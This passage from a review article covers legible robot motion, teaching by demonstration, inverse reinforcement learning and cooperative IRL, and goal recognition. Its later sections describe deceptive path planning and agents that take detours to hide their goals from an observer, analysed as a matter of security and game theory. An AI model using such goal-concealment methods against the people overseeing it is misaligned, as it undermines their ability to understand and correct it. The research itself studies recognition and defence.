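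In their example, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks the word might be HABS. The best first move for either word is to pick up the H and put it on the table. The robot instead picks up the S and builds ASH on top of the B. This makes its goal clear, but the robot can't finish the word without taking the stack apart. If it thinks the observer is still unconvinced, it can remove the A and put it back. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult showed a toddler that he wanted to put something in a closed cupboard by repeatedly bumping into it.

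The robot doesn't have to make progress towards BASH while it is communicating, and its plan may take it further away. MacNally and colleagues report that their planner conveyed the goal faster than planners that only pursued it, across several domains and all three stereotypes. This comparison measures the benefit of transparency but doesn't count the delay to the agent's task. A robot that has to finish the word on time would need a limit on how long it communicates.

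### Legibility as a regulariser

A designer may already have an agent that performs well and want to make it more legible without training it again. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, do this by adjusting the values that the agent uses to choose actions:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P(\pi^* \mid s,a)$$

Here π* is the agent's own policy, and P is the probability an observer would assign to π* after seeing action a in state s. The logarithm is zero when the observer is certain of π* and falls as she becomes less sure. This extra term is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages unwanted behaviour, and α sets its weight.

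Raising the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.88 adds 0.57α to an action's value, so the agent will take an extra step costing 1 to get this improvement only if α is above about 1.8. The regulariser depends only on the current action, so the agent won't start a detour whose benefit comes later, though it might in a policy-legible MDP.

The observer infers which policy the agent is following, so the agent doesn't need a destination. Persiani and Hellström tested the method in simulated tunnels, 200 cells long and 12 wide, with patches of four colours. The agent earned 1 point for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the run. A neural network learned the values from 30,000 tunnels with one colour each. The agent then went through 200 tunnels with all four colours at each setting of α.

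| α | Share of possible reward, own colour | Share of possible reward, other colours | Runs without a collision | Average probability of the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

Without the regulariser, the observer assigns the agent's true policy a probability only slightly above 0.25, which is what she would get by treating all four colours as equally likely. With α = 1, the agent avoids the other colours and this probability rises to 0.48, while the agent's reward falls by only 5%.

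Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only at high values of α, but collisions rose from about 1% of runs to 5% even at the lowest setting. At α = 5, an action after which the true policy has a probability of 0.14 loses about 10 points, the same as the immediate penalty for hitting an obstacle. A designer who cares about safety would have to forbid collisions instead of trading them against legibility.

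Persiani and Hellström's later paper on the Mirror Agent Model restates the method and these results. It also reports an experiment in which a robot told people some of its planned actions, starting with the most informative. People guessed its goal much sooner than when it announced the plan in forward or reverse order. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved part of the goal.

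### Choosing among ordinary plans

Standard planning programs can also produce legible plans if another program scores their output. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, ask an existing planner for up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They run goal recognition after every step of each plan, average the results, and subtract γ times the plan's length. They then choose the plan with the highest score. The observer judges each goal by dividing the cost of its best plan by the cost of its best plan that includes the actions she has seen.

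A robot may know things that the observer doesn't, so Persiani and Hellström compute legibility with the observer's model of the task and cost with the robot's model. In their illustration, a rescue robot has found obstacles in a building, but its commander's map doesn't show them. The robot chooses the route that best reveals its destination on the commander's map, even though that route crosses some of the obstacles.

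They tested the method on nine standard domains, with ten problems from each and four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plans with optimal ones for an observer who sees every action. (The caption to the published results swaps the labels for legibility and cost, as the text and the formulas show.)

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
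|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 times | 1.10 times | 1.26 times | 1.10 times |
| Kitchen | 1.43 times | 1.26 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times |
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Block-words | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Grid | 1.03 times | 1.35 times | 1.00 times | 1.22 times |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

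The number of extra steps needed to make a plan more legible depends on the task. In the campus domain, plans became about a third more legible with 10% more steps, while in the grid domain 35% more steps barely improved legibility. The very long plans for logistics and block-words contain loops that raise the legibility score without advancing the task. With γ = 0.1, the method chose plans almost the same as the optimal ones in every domain.

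With γ = 0, increasing the number of plans from 100 to 200 raised the average legibility gain from 1.43 to 1.54 but also raised the average plan length from 1.47 to 2.09 times the optimum. When the observer missed 80% of the actions and their details, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. Persiani and Hellström suggest that legible planning works better with missing information in domains where some actions serve only one goal. They didn't test whether people found the plans more legible.

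### Different observers

An agent that is perfectly legible to the observer it models can still confuse a person who remembers more, sees less or judges wasted steps differently than that modeled observer.

| Method | What the observer takes into account | How she judges goals or policies | What limits the cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-legible MDP | The current state and action | By the action's value under each goal | No separate limit |
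| Legible and observer-aware MDPs | The whole history | Usually by Bayes' rule, assuming mostly efficient actions | A limit per step, or a task cost in the reward |
| Observer-aware MDP with partial sight | Everything her sensors have shown | By the same rule, applied to what she sees | A small task cost, where needed |
| Transparent planning | All actions so far | By one of three recognition programs | No limit while the agent communicates |
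| Regulariser | The current state and action | By how likely each policy makes the action | The original values, weighed against α |
| Choosing among plans | The actions so far, except any she misses | By how much longer the actions make each plan | A penalty on length |

The memoryless observer models someone who glances at a robot now and then. A colleague who has watched the robot from the start would not need to be shown its goal again at every step, so she may find some of its detours pointless. The observer-aware MDP avoids such detours, but only if its estimate of her belief is accurate. If she looked away when the robot made its goal clear, the robot may act as if she already knows it.

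### Legible teammates

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) studied pairs of simulated agents in which the observer must act on what it infers, whereas the observers in these earlier models only watch. A leader knows the order in which the pair must complete several goals, and a follower infers each goal from the leader's actions using Bayes' rule. The follower always acts optimally for the goal it has inferred. The leader acts optimally for the current goal in one condition and follows a policy from a policy-legible MDP in the other.

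Neural networks learn the policies in two stages. The agents first learn to perform the task well together. The leader then learns a legible policy while its partner's policy stays fixed. During training, each agent can take the other's actions into account, but afterwards each chooses its own actions.

In the first task, the pair had to collect six pieces of food, and neither agent could pick one up alone. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on grids of seven sizes, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20. With a legible leader, the pair finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven sizes. On the other two, the difference was only about one step (38 instead of 39 on the 5-by-5 grid and 54 instead of 55 on the 8-by-8 grid).

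The follower recognised the next piece of food up to one step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and between about 8 and 17 steps sooner on the larger ones. Faria and colleagues call the difference significant for every size, but their p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On a large grid, the leader has more room to keep away from the other food, and a follower that guesses wrongly has further to walk back. The leader's detours can therefore save the pair time even though they lengthen its own route.

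In the second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order while the prey ran away. On a 10-by-10 grid, pairs with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the others. The advantage disappeared on larger grids, where both kinds of pair took about 135 steps on the 15-by-15 grid and 315 on the 20-by-20. Followers of a legible leader still recognised the next prey sooner on the 15-by-15 grid, but this didn't shorten the hunt.

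Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid, the time a legible leader spends signalling gives the prey a chance to group together, while an optimal leader goes straight for the next prey. They propose a leader that acts legibly while the prey are spread out and switches to the optimal policy when the prey start to cluster.

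## Showing a task and doing a task

A legible agent changes its behaviour to reveal its goal. People do something similar when they teach by demonstration, but they often want to teach more than a destination. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping raw meat away from other food, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly, so that he learns why it matters. Doing a task means choosing the behaviour that earns the most reward, while showing it means choosing the behaviour that best teaches an observer what the reward is.

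A reward function assigns a value to each outcome or action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this function from behaviour, and most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task.

### Two readings of the same path

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn from a person's walk whether it may also cross the grass. Suppose that in case A the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good. Someone who is just walking then takes the pavement path p half the time and the grass path q half the time. In case B the grass is forbidden, and she always takes p. The robot starts by treating A and B as equally likely.

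A literal observer assumes that she is only doing the task. If it sees q, it is certain of A. If it sees p, it calculates

$$P(A \mid p) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Now suppose she wants to teach the robot. In Ho and colleagues' model, a demonstrator prefers paths that would lead a literal observer to the true reward function:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{path} \mid \text{reward}) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(\text{reward} \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}$$

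The higher α is, the more often she takes the most informative path. With α = 1, the weights in case A are 1/3 for p and 1 for q, so she takes q three times out of four. In case B she still always takes p.

A pedagogic observer expects this kind of teaching. When it sees p, it reasons that she would probably have walked on the grass if she could:

$$P(A \mid p) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1} = \frac{1}{5}$$

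The same walk along the pavement is therefore stronger evidence against the grass if the robot thinks she is teaching.

### How people show a task

Ho and colleagues tested the model with two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible reward locations. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the reward. The "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the task. The partner would see their moves but did not know the reward's location.

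One reward location was up and to the right of the start. Going up first is the clearer route, because going right first could also lead to the one in the lower right-hand corner. For this location and one other, people in the show group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the do group. They did so even though every route would have revealed the reward by ending there. When the reward was in the lower right-hand corner, the show group also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

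The second experiment was about rewards that carry over to new places. A grid had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. The show group also knew that another person would watch them, apply the lesson to a different grid, and earn points that counted towards the demonstrator's bonus.

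The do group mostly took efficient routes. The show group visited a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the do group. A standard IRL program, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, learned the rewards more accurately from the show group's routes than from the do group's.

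Both groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles took time but didn't reduce the score. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people would give up to teach.

### Planning over the observer's beliefs

The 2016 model has a related gap, since its demonstrator compares paths only by what they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a demonstrator who plans step by step and cares about both the task and the lesson. Her reward for each step is

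$$r_{\text{show}} = r + \kappa\,(b' - b)$$

where r is the ordinary reward, and b and b′ are the probabilities that a literal observer gives to the truth before and after the step. The weight κ sets how much she cares about teaching. With κ = 5, she would give up as much as 2 points to raise the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

If later rewards count in full, the teaching bonuses for a whole route add up to κ times the difference between the observer's last belief and first. It then doesn't matter whether the observer learns the truth early or late, whereas legible motion aims to reveal the goal early. (The 2018 model discounts later rewards, which favours early lessons somewhat.)

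The researchers tested whether showing helps human learners by showing all 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Half of the observers were told that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to teach them. Demonstrations from the show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, which would raise someone from 80% correct to about 86%. Telling observers that they were being taught multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

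In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) then tested demonstrations that could lose the demonstrator points. In a new grid, players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers were strong in some rounds, working three times in four, and weak in others, working one time in four. The 41 people in the show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if their jumpers were strong or weak, while another 39 people just played the game.

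A player who tries to jump over a red tile loses 2.5 points on average with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so even a failed attempt is evidence that the jumper is strong. People in the show group made 0.71 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. If they had thought their partners were only counting how often the jumpers worked, they could have shown this by jumping over harmless tiles. A model in which the demonstrator expects the observer to reason about her intentions predicted the risky jumps, but a model without this expectation did not.

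A further 320 people watched these rounds. Demonstrations from the show group again led to more correct answers, but telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them made no difference. (The paper reports that correctness rose by a factor of 2.31, but its regression coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to odds 2.46 times as high.)

Knowing that a demonstration is a lesson may matter more when the action would otherwise seem pointless. Ho and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by Butler and Markman, in which an adult who was tidying up put a magnetic block on some paperclips. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks than those who saw the adult do it by accident or without comment. Three-year-olds did not show the same pattern. In their model, a literal observer can explain the action only as a mistake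 in tidying up, while a pedagogic observer can take it as a lesson about the block.

### Which assumption is safer

A robot often can't tell whether a person is teaching it. If it wrongly assumes that she is, it will draw conclusions that are too strong. In the lawn example, someone who is just walking takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed. A pedagogic observer who sees her take the pavement gives a probability of 1/5 that the grass is allowed, when the evidence justifies 1/3.

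The table scores each observer by the squared probability it gives to the wrong case, averaged over both cases and the paths the person might take, so lower scores are better.

| Observer | Person just walking | Person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Pedagogic | 0.180 | 0.100 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff U. In the ranking below, the first letter stands for a person who is teaching (T) or only doing the task (D), and the second for a pedagogic (P) or literal (L) robot:

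$$U_{TP} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{DL} \ge U_{DP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a teacher, and the third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a doer. The second holds as long as teaching a literal robot works at least as well as doing the task without considering the robot.

The literal robot is safer in that its worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worst. But a designer can choose only the robot, not the person, and the proof does not establish which robot does better on average. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.011 with a teacher and loses 0.013 with someone just walking, so it is better if more than about 55% of people are teaching. If the robot only had to name the more likely case, the choice wouldn't matter, because both robots would always give the same answer.

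Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot watching the do group identified the rewards less accurately than a literal robot watching the show group. More surprisingly, when both robots watched the show group, the literal one did slightly better, although the difference was not significant.

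One reason may be that people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the do group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the show group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also differ from the teaching model in other ways.

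A more accurate model of people might seem the obvious remedy, but giving the pedagogic robot a better-fitting mixture of doing and teaching did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards. There are nine observations, three from people with one objective and six from people with another. The model that predicts behaviour better gives the nine true objectives a combined probability of 0.125, while the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper prints a formula for the second value that comes to 0.099, which would contradict the claim, but this is a mistake in an exponent.)

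The result depends on the robot's prior, which assigns the two objectives equal probability although one is twice as common in the data. The model that predicts less accurately happens to offset this error. With the correct prior, the more accurate model would also be better at inferring the objective.

A robot could also try to work out how each person teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a robot that learns the person's teaching strategy together with the reward, which improved its policies. The policies stayed about as good as an ideal learner's even when unexpected noise in the demonstrations led the robot to misjudge the strategy.

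Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead, but people can also learn to teach better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on demonstrating a motor skill with only eight examples. Robot learning improved by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills new to them.

### When the best demonstration is not the best performance

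Someone who also benefits from what the robot does later has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this incentive in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), which they propose as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. CIRL is a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot can both increase their shared reward, though the rules require neither.

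In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples if she ignores the robot. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

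She is indifferent between the two choices when

$$2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 1 + 50,$$

which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55. Between these values she should make one of each, while someone maximising the reward of her own turn would do so only at exactly 0.5. The example proves that expert performance is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects an expert.

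Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot used a standard IRL method to learn from one route, then acted alone from a random starting point. Their illustration shows a map with two rewarding areas. An expert demonstrator went straight to the more rewarding one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator visited both. Across the simulations, robots that watched instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward through mistakes about the objective than robots that watched expert ones.

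The robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly efficient but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route. If it expects perfection, it assumes the route is the best one, but many reward functions can share the same best route, so the demonstrator has no way to show which one is correct.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty of solving these games by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. In the solutions to larger games, the human teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan rank this pairing best, but it requires both players to follow the same plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people and robots cannot simply be programmed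 to coordinate like this.

### Machines that teach people their objectives

The roles can also be reversed, with a machine teaching people its objective. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied this with a simulated self-driving car. Its objective was a weighted sum of features such as distance from other cars, acceleration and progress towards its goal. Unlike a legible robot, the car always drove in the best way for its objective, without exaggeration, and taught people through the choice of situations they were shown. Changing lanes on an empty road reveals little about the weights, but cutting in front of another car suggests that the car gives more weight to speed than to keeping its distance.

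The program picks situations one at a time from 21,216 possibilities, choosing whichever most raises the probability an observer would give to the true objective. This requires a model of the observer. An exact observer rejects every objective for which the car's path was even slightly worse than the best possible path. One example was enough for such an observer, but people can't compare paths so precisely. Huang and colleagues therefore tried five approximate models, in which an objective that calls for a path close enough to the observed one stays possible or loses only some of its probability.

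The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, participants chose which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. The best model compared paths by the physical distance between them and either kept or rejected each objective. People taught with it scored significantly higher than those taught with the exact model (p = 0.025), but the researchers had picked it as the best of five using the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

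The method did not significantly outperform eight randomly chosen examples (p = 0.23). This seems to be because people who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging in front of others, expected it to use that strategy every time. They did worse on the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover every strategy, the method did beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for multiple comparisons). Showing more examples did not help by itself. People seem to copy patterns directly from a machine's behaviour as well as reason about its objective, and the model leaves out this copying.

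Later work tries to track the learner's beliefs during the lesson. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that chooses examples where the robot will act differently from what the learner probably expects. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) reports that this method improved people's answers about ideas introduced late in the lesson but worsened their answers about early ones, perhaps because the lesson moved on too quickly.

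Lee and colleagues therefore added tests. In their example, a delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each move. It first takes two extra moves to avoid mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. The learner might now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. The robot next drives straight through mud where a detour would take four extra moves, so the learner can conclude that the penalty for mud is between that of two and four moves. The robot then asks the learner to predict its route in a new case. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct route, gives another example and tests again. In a user study, this reduced the reward lost through wrong answers by 43% compared with a baseline.

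People still find complicated policies hard to learn from examples. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) notes an apparent ceiling on their understanding of subtle policies, even after several kinds of help. She borrowed a method from mathematics teaching in which learners correct a wrong solution. Her participants corrected faulty robot routes and explained their reasoning, and the results suggest that this helped them remember the policy for longer. (These routes were exercises to correct, unlike a deceptive agent's false demonstrations.) The participants who predicted the robot best reasoned in a way that resembled IRL, by working out what the robot valued.

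Part of this limit may come from using demonstrations at all. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstrations were more robust than language when teacher and learner perceived things differently, but were less likely to convey nuanced information. A robot that has shown people roughly how much weight it gives to avoiding mud might do better to tell them the exact weight.

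## The assumption that the agent cooperates

Someone who demonstrates a task wants the observer to understand it, as does a robot that moves legibly. Other actors don't care whether anyone can tell what they are doing, and some would rather hide it. An inference from behaviour to a goal rests on four premises:

1. The true goal is on the observer's list.
2. The actor follows a legal plan, meaning one that the observer's assumptions allow.
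3. The actor does not act to hide its goal.
4. The observer draws inferences in the way the planner or designer expects.

Legible planning needs an actor that wants to be understood, because only such an actor will change its route to show its goal. Goal recognition design also covers actors who are trying to hide their goals, provided it correctly bounds what they might do. Its measure, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), is the furthest an actor can get before its goal must become clear. This is a maximum over all legal plans, so the guarantee holds whatever the actor's reason for choosing a plan.

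### Goals missing from the list

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of defining the problem so that the true goal is always among the candidate goals. Masters and Vered suggest that researchers also study cases where the goal is outside any known set or the actor changes its mind.

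The usual remedy is to add "something else" to the list of possible goals, but this helps only when the behaviour fits the listed goals badly. Suppose an airport passenger is going to a pharmacy halfway up the left wall. Every step also fits a shortest walk to the left gate. An officer who gives "something else" a weight of 0.01, as in earlier examples, will still be 97% sure that the left gate is the goal when the passenger reaches the pharmacy.

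The officer could add the pharmacy to the list, but adding a goal can never lower the wcd and often raises it. With the barrier in front of the entrance, adding the pharmacy raises the wcd from 0 to 4, because a passenger going to the left gate can walk past the pharmacy on the way. A longer list is therefore less likely to omit the agent's real goal, but the designer may have to accept a weaker guarantee.

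### Plans the observer did not expect

Masters and Vered found that many researchers say they assume a rational actor but mean different things by it. For some, a rational actor takes no unnecessary steps, while for others it only prefers lower-cost plans. Researchers also usually judge the actor by the observer's estimate of action costs, so an actor with other costs or purposes can look irrational even when its actions suit them.

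Standard tests may also make recognition programs look more reliable than they are. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the usual test problems come from a single type of planning program and don't include different plans for the same goal. They generated five plans for each goal and tested a leading landmark-based recognition program. The table shows the share of its selected goals that were correct, first when success on one of the five plans was enough, and then when it had to succeed on all five.

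| Share of actions seen | One success enough | All five required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the program's good results on the old tests to planner bias, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Five successes are harder to achieve than one, even if all the plans are equally difficult. The researchers also hid a random selection of actions from each plan, so some plans may have lost more useful evidence than others. When the program saw every action, the choice of plan hardly mattered. The wcd avoids this sampling problem because it covers every legal plan.

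Goal recognition design still depends on how legal plans are defined. A model learned from people's behaviour, like that of Kasumba and colleagues, can describe typical people more accurately, but it gives no guarantee for people who behave unusually or try to hide their goals. A limit on deviations is cruder but covers everyone who stays within it.

### A budget for detours

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, give actors a budget for detours. A plan π for goal g is legal if

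$$C(\pi) \le C^*(g) + b_g$$

where $C^*(g)$ is the lowest cost of reaching g and $b_g$ is the budget. A larger budget can never lower the wcd, because every plan that was legal before is still legal.

In the airport, the shortest walk to either gate takes six steps, so a budget of two extra steps allows eight. Suppose a passenger has taken n steps and could still reach either gate within the budget. The gates are four steps apart, so her distances to them add up to at least four. The two complete walks therefore total at least 2n + 4 steps. Each is at most eight steps, so they total at most 16, and n can't exceed 6. She can reach this limit in the middle of the far wall, two steps from each gate, so the wcd is 6. The single barrier makes no difference, since she can go around it.

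Three barriers, as in Keren and colleagues' 2019 paper, bring the wcd back to 0 if they block the step ahead from the entrance and from the squares to its immediate left and right. Anyone who turns left then has to follow the left wall and would need ten steps in all to reach the right gate.

This works only if passengers never turn back. Someone who steps left, returns to the entrance and then takes a shortest walk to the right gate uses exactly eight steps. Her first two steps reveal nothing, and no arrangement of ordinary barriers can prevent this. The designer would also need turnstiles that stop people from returning to the entrance.

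The table gives the wcd for passengers who don't turn back.

| Extra steps allowed | No barrier | One barrier | Three barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A designer who expects two extra steps when passengers may take four will calculate a wcd of 0, but the true value is 8, the same as in a hall with no barriers at all. (The 2019 paper also says that a budget of at least four steps raises the wcd by 2, which matches neither this count nor the paper's own example.)

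### Careless and deliberate detours

Keren and colleagues' 2015 paper applies budgets to two kinds of actor. A naive actor takes detours because it doesn't know its surroundings well, while a deliberate one takes them to mislead the observer. In the general problem, every actor has a budget and can use it in any way. In a special case called bounded deception, only actors with one of the goals have a budget, and they use it to appear, for as long as possible, to be taking an optimal route to another goal.

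The wcd in the open hall is 5 if only passengers for the right gate have a budget of two steps, and 6 if all passengers do. With the same budget, the general version never gives a lower wcd than bounded deception, because it allows all the same plans and more. A designer who has allowed for careless passengers has therefore also allowed for deceptive ones who waste no more steps.

In tests on four domains, the wcd rose steadily with the budget, but redesign could still lower it. With a budget of four steps, removing up to four actions lowered the wcd in 42% of problems in grid navigation, 61% in IPC-Grid+ and 35% in block-words. In logistics, with a budget of two steps and up to two removals, redesign lowered it in 87%. The search finished within an hour for only 23% to 58% of problems, depending on the domain, so a longer search might have found more improvements.

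Budgets also make the wcd much harder to compute. The planner has to track how many steps each of its two imaginary passengers has taken, and a passenger who arrives early has to wait. In block-words, the average time rose from about 1 second for optimal actors to 377 seconds with the faster of two new methods. That method solved only 80% of the problems within the half-hour limit.

### Recognition as a game

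An observer can't use the wcd to decide what to do while the goal is still unclear, and someone has to choose the budget. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, address both problems by treating recognition as a game. An adversary heads for one of several targets, and only it knows which. At every step it moves to a neighbouring square while the observer chooses a target to protect. The observer gains d points for each step the adversary takes, plus q points whenever it protects the correct target, and the adversary loses the same amounts. A longer route gives the observer more points, so the adversary has a reason to keep its route short even without a fixed budget.

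The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The observer protects targets at random, with probabilities that depend on the adversary's position. If it protects the true target with probability f(s) when the adversary is at s, a step from s costs the adversary

$$d + q f(s).$$

The adversary then takes the route with the lowest total under these values. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the observer's best probabilities among strategies that ignore the adversary's earlier route. Ang and colleagues prove that the adversary can't gain by using its history against such a strategy, but they leave open whether the observer could do better by remembering the route.

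They then let the observer penalise some moves in advance. In one example with two equally likely targets, protecting the correct target was worth 10 points per step, and the observer's expected score was 30 without penalties. Penalising the best three moves raised it to 43.3. A greedy method, which repeatedly penalises the move the adversary is most likely to make, raised it to 40. Some of these gains may not come from better recognition, because the adversary could still make a penalised move and lose 10 points to the observer.

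Ang and colleagues argue that wcd is unsuitable for strategic actors because it doesn't reflect how such actors behave. This is a fair criticism of the version that assumes optimal plans. With a large enough budget, wcd still limits how long a strategic actor can stay ambiguous, but it doesn't determine how the observer should divide its resources during that time.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, find an equilibrium for a similar game with two goals, in which the observer sees each move before responding. In the airport, suppose the officer can post one guard for every step the passenger takes, and can't move the guards afterwards. If both gates are equally likely, her equilibrium strategy is to pick one gate and post a guard there whenever the passenger gets closer to it than ever before. Otherwise she posts the guard at the other gate.

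An officer who knew the passenger's gate could post six guards there. Against a strategic passenger, the officer can guarantee an average of four guards at the correct gate in the open hall, 4.5 with one barrier and five with three. The single barrier removes all ambiguity for passengers who take shortest routes, but it recovers only a quarter of the two-guard shortfall against a strategic passenger.

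Rostobaya and colleagues also tested an observer who assumed that the adversary was moving efficiently. In one grid with obstacles, this observer scored 11, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium strategy. Without obstacles, the two did equally well. The difference might be larger against an adversary who planned to exploit the mistaken assumption.

Movement also limits deception in a way that messages don't. Rostobaya and colleagues note that a false move takes time and energy, while a false signal on a computer network can take almost none. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes a result by Masters and Sardina that hiding a destination stops being worthwhile once the agent is within a certain distance of it. Their analysis assumes that the observer doesn't expect deception.

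### Whether a legible act is believable

If a porter turns right at the entrance to show that it is going to the right-hand gate, the officer has to decide whether to believe it. Economists study this problem with signalling games, in which a sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses how to act. *Issues in Communication Game* explains that when a message has no effect except through the receiver's response, it carries information only if what the sender wants the receiver to do depends on what the sender knows. If every porter wants the officer to open the right-hand gate, wherever it is going, she learns nothing from the announcement "I'm going right."

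A signal that costs something can be more informative. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers pay a high wage $w_H$ to workers they believe to be of a high type and a low wage $w_L$ to the rest. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives a condition under which a signal can separate the two types:

$$c_H \le w_H - w_L \le c_L$$

Here $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of the signal to the high and low types. The higher wage must be worth the cost to the high type but not to a low type imitating it. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which both types behave alike, so the condition makes honest signalling possible but doesn't guarantee it.

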